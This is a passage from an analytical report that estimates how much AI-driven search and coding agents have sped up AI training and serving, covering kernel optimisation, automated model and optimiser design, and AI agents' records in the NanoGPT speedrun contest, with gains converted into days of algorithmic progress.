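which is 0.6 days of progress at the threefold rate. The best case of 10.5% would give 2.1 days. If the agent could also make the backward pass 3% faster, the average gain would come to 1.9 days.

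The agent had the source code of FlashAttention-4 among its reference materials, so its kernel relies heavily on human design. Measuring the gain against FlashAttention-4 accounts for this fairly well, because that gain includes only what the search added.

### Recommendation models and serving costs

The largest machine-found training gain that any big technology company reports is Meta's, on models that rank advertisements. Meta's post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that new kernels from the system of the same name raised one ads model's training throughput by more than 25% on MTIA, Meta's own chip. They also raised the inference throughput of another ads model, Andromeda, by more than 60% on Nvidia chips. Both figures are for whole models.

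At threefold progress a year, a 25% gain equals 74 days of progress and a 60% gain equals 156 days. But the threefold rate comes from language models, and recommendation models may not improve at the same pace. The 60% gain also comes from running a trained model more efficiently.

These gains are large partly because advertising models use many unusual operations. Chip makers' standard libraries cover common operations such as matrix multiplication. But Meta's ranking models also use more than 200 operations just to prepare their input data, according to the technical paper *KernelEvolve* (2025), and no library has a tuned kernel for most of them. MTIA adds a second difficulty because its documentation is not public, so no outside language model has learned to program it. Meta's system retrieves the relevant manual pages for each task and adds them to the prompt.

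Individual kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as they do in PyTorch, the standard software for building models. The 17-fold gain came on MTIA, for part of the training calculation for RMSNorm, a simple rescaling step. The full run speeds up by much less. If a kernel takes 5% of the run time, making it 17 times as fast speeds up the run by 4.9%.

Some kernels are valuable because they let an operation run on the new chip. Without one, Meta may have to run that part of the model on separate ordinary servers. In one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to each request, and Meta has less than 100 milliseconds in total to choose an advertisement. A compute-equivalent gain does not capture the benefit of being able to use the chip.

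OpenAI's published savings are in serving (running finished models for users). OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote and optimised the kernels it runs on, and that this work, together with the model's other kernel improvements, reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%. This is an efficiency gain of 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. OpenAI had trained the model specifically to write kernels in two of OpenAI's programming languages, and had built software to check the results for correctness.

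GPT-5.6 Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, so one pass of the large model can yield several tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, and the result made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This gain shouldn't be multiplied by the 1.25, because generating tokens is only part of the cost of serving.

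Serving savings can free chips for training, though they do not make training itself more efficient. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for serving and half for training. If it needed 20% fewer chips for serving, it could move a tenth of all its chips to training, which would then have 20% more. Measures of algorithmic progress would treat this the same as buying more chips. OpenAI says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so it may well use the freed chips to serve more users. Some of the savings probably do reach training, since teaching a model to reason requires it to generate a lot of text.

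OpenAI's description of this work as autonomous needs some qualification, because people were still involved in most coding tasks for serving systems. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 25% of these tasks on their own.

Outsiders cannot check most of the figures for machine-found savings, because Google, Meta and OpenAI measured their own production systems and did not publish the underlying data. Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve, and OpenAI's post promotes its models. The attention results are somewhat easier to judge because Chen and colleagues used FlashAttention-4's public timing script and test settings, although they too work for a company that benefits from the result.

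### Why the starting point matters

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training 1% faster, but Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and also got a better model, according to the 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues. A doubling equals 230 days of progress at the threefold annual rate and would meet the standard for a landmark.

Google's engineers had worked for years on Gemini's training software, and the search improved on their rule for one kernel by 23%. The update does not describe what Klarna was using before. Klarna's main business is payments, so it is unlikely to have tuned its software as thoroughly as Google had. Known techniques alone can produce a gain of this size, as switching from Hugging Face's software to Megatron-LM did for GPT-2.

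Klarna's doubling is therefore probably closer to catch-up progress than to progress at the frontier. It saves Klarna as much computation as a new discovery of the same size would, but it adds to the field's total progress only to the extent that the methods were new. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that customers supply the starting program, which only has to solve the problem, "even if sub-optimally". A large improvement is easier when the starting program is poor.

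The video company HeyGen has published a step-by-step record that shows how the starting point affects the measured speedup. In *Auto-Optim*, Somov (2026) had a coding agent speed up a decoder, the part of a video model that produces the final frames. The agent cut the time from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds, a 3.02-fold speedup. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cut the time to 8.42 seconds, and other standard measures, including torch.compile, a tool that generates kernels automatically, cut it further to 6.64 seconds.

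In Somov's experience, most teams stop there. Measured from 6.64 seconds, the agent's gain is only a factor of 1.39, and on a log scale about 70% of the original gain came from steps any competent engineer would have taken. The remaining 30% came from the agent, which got stuck on tiny adjustments until Somov added a rule telling it to try a structural change. It then rewrote how the decoder stores intermediate results, which let the compiler treat a whole block as one unit.

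Nvidia's agent provides a better comparison because Chen and colleagues also used it on several other operations. But they gave it seven days for some operations and one day for others, and the chips varied.

| Operation | Existing version | Speed-up of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | FlashAttention-4 | 1.03 on average |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | Nvidia's own library | 1.05 to 1.06 |
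| Grouped matrix multiplication with 4-bit numbers | OpenAI's reference | 1.10 |
| Sparse attention, which skips part of the calculation | MiniMax's official version | 1.49 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer with 8-bit numbers | A public benchmark's reference | 1.60 |
| GatedDeltaNet, a recent alternative to attention | An open-source library | Up to 4.1 |

The agent improved on expert-written versions by 3% for standard attention and up to 310% for GatedDeltaNet. Experts have had much longer to work on standard attention, which nearly every language model uses. The size of a machine-found gain most likely depends at least as much on how thoroughly people have already tuned the code as on the quality of the search.

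In shorter runs of about 11 hours on an older chip, the agent's kernel for one operation beat the reference on 60% of workloads, while its kernel for another did so on only 10.5%.

Benchmarks can exaggerate gains for the same reason. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels that were faster than the PyTorch baseline on all 250 kernel-writing problems in KernelBench. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* describes a stricter version, KernelBench-Verified, whose baseline uses a faster number format and whose tests include hidden inputs. The best of seven language models had an average speed-up of 1.43 under the original conditions and 0.88 under the stricter ones, so its kernels were slower on average than ordinary PyTorch. More than a quarter of its correct kernels also had higher peak memory use.

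Those models could not revise their code after running it, so the result is weak evidence about searches that last for days. But it shows that a stronger baseline can turn an apparent 43% gain into a loss. Google's 1% is more informative than many bigger numbers because it is an improvement over software that a leading developer was using to train its best models.

### Fast, cheap and repeatable

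The best argument for these gains is how little time they took. AlphaEvolve's kernel search took days, while engineers would have needed months, or weeks according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. Nvidia's agent took about 30 minutes to convert its attention kernel to support grouped-query attention. Many newer models use this method, in which several parts of the attention calculation share stored data. The converted kernel was on average 2.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 80 cases.

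The time saved matters most when there are many kernels to write. *KernelEvolve* estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each type of chip, and Meta needs thousands of these kernel-chip combinations. A thousand would take one engineer roughly 40 to 160 years. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of that work obsolete. Experts would never get to most of these kernels, so the alternative to a decent machine-found kernel is often an untuned one.

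Anthropic offers an extreme example of time saved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, the company told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to write or convert almost all the kernels needed to run one of its models on a new AMD chip. Anthropic says this kind of job used to take dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months. The three days of work covered only prompt processing, at what the company calls a useful level of performance. This is a gain in development speed, not efficiency, so it should not go into the table of time-equivalents as if 6 months of engineering were 6 months of algorithmic progress. The practical benefit is that Anthropic can buy and use another company's chips much sooner.

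AI systems seem to have improved quickly at writing kernels. In August 2025, AMD researchers published an agent that wrote correct versions of 19 of 30 expert-written kernels, and its kernels ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts'. By July 2026, an AMD executive was saying that AI-written kernels were sometimes better than the most carefully hand-tuned versions.

The searches can also use much less chip time than they save. Nvidia's agent spent 24 hours on a single chip for each of three operations in the table. The example training run of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP took about 136,000 chip-hours, so a 1% saving on one such run is worth 1,360 chip-hours, more than 50 times the 24 used by one search. This leaves out the cost of running the language model, which Chen and colleagues do not give, and the engineers' time to set up the tests. But frontier runs are far larger than the example, and the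 saving grows with the size of the run while the search time stays the same.

Small gains can add up if searches keep finding them. A 1% gain every month, each applying to the whole run, would compound to 1.01^12 = 1.127 after a year, equal to 40 days of progress at the threefold rate. Added to threefold progress from other sources, that would be about 10% of the year's total. The gains would have to come from different parts of the system, because improving the kernel in Gemini's training could yield at most 5.6%, and utilisation can't exceed 100%.

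The published record does not yet show such a sequence in the training of a frontier model. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria still cited the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures that Google had announced in May. The May 2026 update describes a much wider range of uses but gives no second figure for Gemini's training time. Google may have made further gains and kept them private.

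## What automated search has found in model design and training methods

Better kernels and schedulers let chips complete a training run faster, while the transformer, compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts changed how models are designed or trained. Since about 2016, researchers have used automated search to look for more changes of the second kind, and they have found a few components that developers still use. The best-supported gains equal weeks or months of algorithmic progress, and no gain from automated search reached twofold in the independent tests below.

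### Swish and the early searches

In 2017 the usual activation function, or non-linear step, was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a replacement by combining simple operations. Each candidate applied functions such as a square or a sine to two inputs, then combined the results with another function, such as multiplication. The simplest candidates were few enough to test exhaustively. Larger ones had about 10^12 possible forms, so a neural network trained by reinforcement learning chose which to try. Each trial trained a small image classifier with the candidate function for 10,000 steps.

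They named the best function Swish:

f(x) = x × sigmoid(βx)

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so Swish looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, by 0.9 percentage points in one model and 0.6 in another. Ramachandran and his co-authors did not convert these gains into an equivalent saving in computation, but they noted that a year of human tuning and enlarging had raised accuracy in the second model's family by 1.3 points.

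People would probably have arrived at Swish without the search. With β set to 1, it is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning. On one small-image test, Swish also scored within 0.2 points of GELU, a human-designed function from 2016, in all three models tried.

Swish is still used in SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish's output by the output of a second path through the block. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) uses a Llama-like design with SwiGLU as its standard test model. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.17-fold gain for SwiGLU, which equals 52 days of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Only part of that gain is due to the search, because people came up with the second path.

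Searches for whole vision networks began slightly earlier. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a similar controller propose network designs and trained 12,800 of them on small images, according to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020). A later search, for one block that could be repeated throughout a network, beat human designs on ImageNet. These claims are about accuracy, so they don't convert directly into savings in computation. People also deserve much of the credit for choosing what to search, since random picks from a well-designed set have matched or beaten evolutionary search. The winning blocks were for a type of image network that language models don't use, and leading vision models have since largely moved to transformers.

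### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) applied evolutionary search to the transformer. The search started from copies of the original transformer and varied two stackable cells, the repeating blocks of a translation model. It stopped training weak candidates early, which left more computation for promising ones. The winning design ran convolution, an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens, alongside attention. It matched the large original transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the 6ND approximation would imply a 1.6-fold gain in training compute efficiency (1/0.624).

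The search cost up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The paper's own method, which avoids training every candidate from scratch, cost about $1,250 a run and found a design that did slightly better in three of four comparisons. Today's standard Llama-style models use neither design.

Two years later, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave evolutionary search much more freedom. Its candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, so evolution could restructure attention itself. The search tested about 25,000 candidates with around 35 million parameters each. Most of the benefit came from squaring the output of ReLU and adding a small convolution after each of the three projections that feed attention.

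Their headline saving is 4.2-fold, for a model with 537 million parameters. How much of this belongs to Primer depends on the older model in the comparison:

| Model | Chip-hours to match the original's final quality | Chip-hours to match the improved transformer's final quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (T5) | 15,700 | Not reached |
| Improved transformer | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

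The improved transformer, which included known refinements such as Swish, was 3.4 times as efficient as the original. Primer added a further factor of 1.2 (4,600/3,800), so about 87% of the headline saving, on a log scale, was available without it. When the runs continued to a harder target, Primer's advantage over the improved transformer rose to a factor of 2.0.

Even that rise doesn't show that Primer's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does. When model size is fixed, the older model eventually gains very little from further training, so a long enough run makes almost any improvement look large. Acknowledging that this comparison can be "gamed", So and colleagues copied a published training setup. When they instead chose the best model size for each compute budget, from 23 million to 385 million parameters, Primer's advantage stayed at roughly the same factor.

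They also compared Primer with a transformer at 1.9 billion parameters and found a threefold saving, though this baseline lacked some of the improved transformer's refinements. Some later language models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4, use squared ReLU. Llama-style models still use SwiGLU and omit the extra convolutions.

### The Lion optimiser

AdamW, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in loss) and of the gradient's square. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from AdamW and used an evolutionary search to insert, delete or change single lines of the program, using 45 mathematical functions.

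The result was Lion. With g for the current gradient and m for its running average, Lion does the following at each step:

update = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down, apart from a separate term that shrinks the parameters slightly. It keeps one average instead of two, which saves memory. The program the search originally produced was much messier, and people removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other lines that made no difference.

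Chen and colleagues at Google claimed that the Lion optimiser cut computation by up to 5-fold for an image classifier and 2.3-fold for an image generator. On two smaller language datasets, it was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But on their largest language dataset, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, they saw no difference in loss between Lion and a standard optimiser at any point in training. Lion's models did slightly better on benchmark questions, although they concede that loss is arguably the more reliable measure.

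Google put Lion into production, including in the model that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion has not replaced AdamW for training large language models.

### What happened in re-tests

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. According to Synced (2021), most of those that helped were minor, added parameters, slowed the model, or had been invented in the codebase used for the tests. SwiGLU was among the changes that did well, so the Primer team included it in their improved transformer.

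The best evidence on optimisers comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each one separately. Many earlier papers had used AdamW with a learning rate from GPT-3's recipe. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, as large a gain as many new optimisers claimed.

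Against the tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast. The leaders were human designs such as Muon and Soap, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues predict from the trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. (That is an extrapolation, and the Chinese model Kimi K2, which is far larger, used a variant of Muon.)

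Measured by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, Lion ranged from slightly better than AdamW to 5% slower, and its disadvantage grew with model size. Chen and colleagues had found that each step ran 2 to 15% faster with Lion than with other optimisers. If both measurements applied to the same run, the 5% token disadvantage would become an overall speedup factor of between 0.97 (0.95 × 1.02) and 1.09 (0.95 × 1.15), equivalent to between 10 days of algorithmic progress lost and 29 days gained.

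Semenov and colleagues view Lion less negatively. They trained 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters, and found that Lion's rank depended on the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Lion did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch but beat AdamW in short runs with 131,000. Lion keeps only the sign of each weight's update, which noise in a small batch can easily flip. The two studies also disagree about Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their larger batches and more extensive tuning.

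The table compares the claims with the results from stronger baselines. It includes Muon as a human design that went through the same test as Lion.

| Finding | Claimed gain | Gain over a stronger baseline | Time-equivalent of the latter at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy | 1.17, as part of SwiGLU | 52 days |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.6, if trained on equal data | Not available | Not available |
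| Primer | 4.2 | 1.2 to 2.0, by its own team | 63 to 230 days |
| Lion, on language | Up to 2 | 0.95 at worst, counted in tokens | 17 days lost |
| Muon, a human design | 2 | 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters | 32 days |

Gains can therefore shrink on re-testing whether people or machines found the method. Swish and Primer look comparable to good human refinements, which gave average gains of 7 to 28% in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, and Lion looks like a typical new optimiser.

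### Newer systems

The most prominent recent result is Disco57, an update rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a system learn the rule from the experience of many game-playing agents. Disco57 scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games (an average that drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results) and beat earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked in games that the search had not used. A second version, Disco103, learned from a wider range of environments and did better still.

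This is probably the clearest case of a machine-found learning method beating human-designed ones in their own field. But it was tested on games, and game scores can't be converted into savings in training computation for a language model. The potential saving also depends on how much of the training budget goes to reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues note that pre-training took over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, so eliminating all other costs would have improved efficiency by a factor of at most 1/0.95, equivalent to 17 days of human-driven progress. The potential gain is larger for models with more of their training budget devoted to learning to reason.

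Researchers still know little about which way of searching for learning rules works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons were severely lacking before theirs. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to find learning rules for games with hidden information (*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*).

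For language models, much of the new work concerns linear attention, which stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than to the square of the length as in standard attention. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) presents ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes linear-attention designs, trains them and analyses the results without human help. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that its developers call state of the art. The first version of the paper reported a total of 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 per experiment, so the models had to be small.

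The 105 designs are alternatives, so their gains can't be multiplied together. The developers leave practical efficiency to future work, and nobody can calculate a design's gain in chip-hours without knowing how fast it runs.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that searched the same area after receiving about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. Its best design improved on DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, by about one point, nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a leading human design. The result is respectable, but calling it "three times the human gain" makes it sound much larger.

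The strongest 2026 result so far may be Context-First DeltaNet, from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). Earlier designs in this family store information in a matrix and correct the matrix when it mispredicts a token's content. The new design adds a vector that holds context common to all lookups. Each error first updates the vector, and only the remaining error updates the matrix. The search evaluated just 63 candidates. The researchers then trained the winner and its rivals at about 1.3 billion parameters and concluded that the winner was still effective.

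This check at a larger size makes the result more credible than tests on small models alone would. However, it compared the design with three other forms of linear attention, and the researchers report loss-based scores and accuracy rather than a saving in computation. The result dates from October 2026, so researchers outside the team have had little time to repeat it.

Other new systems design models for tasks other than language. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes a starting design and decides which parts may vary, and a conventional search then tries the variations. The tests include images on a sphere and fluid flow through porous material.

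### Whether the cost of trials explains the small gains

Primer shows why searches for new designs have to rely on small training runs. An average trial took 1.1 chip-hours, so 25,000 trials took about 27,500 chip-hours. Training one 1.9-billion-parameter model for the final comparison took 71,800 chip-hours, on newer and faster chips. Testing every candidate at that size would have taken the team's 512 chips about 400 years.

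Small trials can't reveal how a gain changes with scale. If this explains automated search's modest record, searches should tend to find changes that help equally at all sizes, along with some that help only in small models. They should miss changes whose benefit appears only at larger scale.

The search that So and colleagues used to design Primer found squared ReLU at 35 million parameters, and the change still helped in a model more than 50 times as large. The search also chose a much wider inner layer, which greatly improved results at 35 million parameters. Primer's final design leaves that layer out because it was less effective in larger models.

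The search that found the optimiser Lion tested candidates in trials of up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the training runs Lion was meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that candidates often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. This began early in half of 50 searches. They then tested the best candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times the original size, and Lion passed. Its advantage still disappeared on the largest language dataset. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, concludes that discovered optimisers need especially careful checks across model sizes.

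Searches also save computation by stopping candidates that perform poorly early on. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that this gives up to 2.4 times as many useful trials for the same budget. But it favours candidates that start fast and may discard one that would have finished ahead. Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers can change rank late in a run, when the learning rate falls.

This explanation fits only some of the major human advances. Small trials could easily have missed compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts, which can show little benefit in small runs. But the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM even in tiny runs, so a search that tried a transformer would have ranked it far ahead. The need to keep trials small can't explain why no search has found another change that helps this much in small runs.

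Good designs are extremely rare among possible programs. When So and colleagues generated random programs as long as a transformer, 78% could not train for more than five minutes. Chen and colleagues tried over two million random optimisers, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. Both teams therefore started from the best human design and made small changes to it. This approach makes improvement likely, but it keeps the search close to what people already know.

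The choice of building blocks can rule out a better method, however much computation the search uses. The search that found Lion lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimisers such as Shampoo. It therefore could not have found Muon or Soap, which came out of that line of work and were among the best optimisers in later tests by Wen and colleagues.

There may also be few large gains left to find in variations on today's transformer. People have worked on optimisers for years with much more freedom than these searches had, but the gains from their best optimisers still shrank to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters.

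Language-model agents could relax some of these limits. They can draw on published research and propose a working design that differs in many places at once, so they waste fewer trials. Finding Context-First DeltaNet took 63 evaluations, about 400 times fewer than finding Primer. If Primer's search compute were divided among 63 candidates, each would get about 440 chip-hours instead of 1.1. With that much compute, a search could train every candidate at several sizes and favour those whose advantage grows with size, although trends fitted to small runs are uncertain.

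The published test of Context-First DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters is a step in this direction, but it is small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/64 of the compute Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable 2023 model.

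## Human and AI records on the same small training tasks

Gains found by humans and by AI usually have different baselines, which makes them hard to compare. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids this problem because each entrant has to beat the current record on the same task. By June 2026, AI agents had supplied roughly 2% of the contest's total progress on a log scale, and nearly 10% of its progress since early 2025.

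### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model, as fast as they can, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27 (e^3.28 = 26.6). The target comes from a copy of the smallest, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained in 45 minutes.

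The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) let entrants change almost anything, including the model's design, the optimiser, the batch size and the kernels, but not the stream of training or test text. Since early 2025, the rules have also barred entrants from adding compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can take half an hour to prepare. Loss varies by chance from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

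Because the target loss is fixed, a method that lowers the loss must be used to shorten the run. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students at Yale did this in May 2026. On their machines, the existing record took 1,440 scheduled steps and reached a loss of 3.2794. Cutting 30 steps saved 1.6 seconds, but the loss rose to 3.2832 and missed the target. The students then added a small correction to attention's output, removing information the model already holds elsewhere. With the correction, 1,410 steps reached 3.2787. The correction takes time to compute, so the net saving was 0.55 seconds out of 80.4, or 0.7%. They had tried a couple of dozen other ideas, most of which made the run worse.

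METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the contest's whole history in an April 2026 note. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With help from a coding agent, METR sorted the records by the depth and origin of the idea behind each one. The four levels of depth were shallow (such as changing one setting), moderate, deep and breakthrough (new research that others adopted widely).

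Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of 1.5, or 11% of the progress on a log scale. Grouped by origin, ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and inventions 1.6, so imports account for about 55% of the progress on the same scale. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. Much of the speedup therefore came from entrants bringing an older training script up to date. Inventions became more common later, making up a third of the records after the first 20.

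### Muon

The only invention among the first 20 records was the optimiser Muon, which Jordan introduced in October 2024 with Jeremy Bernstein. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of the gradient. But it treats each layer's update as a matrix made up of separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so weak directions in the gradient also get a substantial update.

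Calculating the directions exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then uses matrix multiplications that change every strength x in the same way, five times over:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction with a starting strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 1.0 ends at about 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. The extra computation takes less than 2% of the training time.

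Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speedup that accounts for just under 7% of the contest's progress to March 2026 on a log scale. Muon came from human experiments in an earlier contest on small images and from a draft paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who suggested the iteration it uses.

Muon also spread well beyond the contest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that it was used to train Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5, with 355 billion, and that PyTorch now includes it among its standard optimisers. It is uncertain how much computation Muon saves in models of that size, since Wen and colleagues measured only a 1.1-fold gain at 1.2 billion parameters. No record set by an AI agent in the contest has had comparable influence.

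### The agents' share

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. The last column shows the logarithm of each gain divided by 3.45, the value of ln(45/1.43).

| Record | Agent | Change | Gain | Log share of the 31-fold total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training and skip connections | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 60 | Locus | Merged kernel for the loss calculation | 0.9% | 0.26% |
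| 69 | Aster | Memory access in kernels | 1.6% | 0.46% |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, and short passages early in training | 1.3% (assumed) | 0.38% |

The gains for Hiverge and Locus come from Cunningham and Shetty. Aster's comes from Wizwand's *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*, a results table whose figures for Hiverge and Locus are nearly the same. Station's is an assumption, equal to the average gain of the 56 records after record 21. (Those records cut the time from 2.997 minutes, as the organisers re-timed it in February 2025, to 1.43.)

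The four shares add up to about 1.4%. According to METR, no record since the 19th has improved the time by more than 8%, so even if Station's gain was that large, the total would be only 3.5%.

Agents hold 5% of the records but a smaller share of the progress, because they entered after the large early gains. Since record 21, their records look typical. The three not set by Station make up 5.4% of the 56 records in that period and 5.0% of the progress. METR rated all four agent records as shallow to moderate, but found them much like a random sample of recent human records. Station found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored one of the program's settings.

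A larger agent result followed in June 2026. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. Wang (2026) reports that the system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 1.031x speedup. The contest had improved at about 1.86x a year over the previous 16 months, so this gain equals about 18 days of progress at that rate.

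If the Recursive run counts as a record, the contest's total gain is 2,700/77.34, or 34.9-fold. The agents' gains multiply to about 1.083-fold, which is 2.2% of the total gain on a log scale (ln 1.083 ÷ ln 34.9). Their share of the progress since the re-timing in February 2025 is about 9.4% on the same scale.

These shares are less exact than they look. METR does not know how closely people directed the four earlier agents, how many attempts failed or how much computation the agents used. Records credited to people can also involve AI help that the official history leaves out. The Yale students, for example, got some of their ideas from research sessions with language models. The shares also depend on who submits results, since a company can run an agent for months and never submit what it finds.

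### What a given budget buys

The size of a record doesn't show how much money was spent to set it, so METR's *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, compares how much improvement humans and agents produce for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal. The agent produces more improvement than humans below that budget and less above it. Formally, if s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that an agent and a human reach by spending x, the horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). METR notes in a separate post on such metrics that the horizon has no finite value if agents do better at every budget.

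To estimate the human effort, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. The two had spent 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the work behind every record, and METR raised its estimates by 58% to match the contributors' reports. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. The whole contest up to April 2026 took an estimated 1,650 hours, or about $250,000.

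METR ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four, including GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon and made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. At $150 an hour, those two amounts would pay for 22 and 15 hours of human work.

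The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by studying how long each step took. But he called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected some as too brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress. Each percentage below is the gain at which the human and agent curves cross, calculated by dividing the horizon by that price.

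| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

If human progress is expensive, the horizon grows but the gain hardly does, because the agents have little more to find. Human progress probably costs more than $2,500, since METR's estimate leaves out the work behind published ideas that entrants borrowed and the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent on thinking and discussion over the year. The agents' costs, by contrast, include their experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the agents' costs without raising the best speed-up by much.

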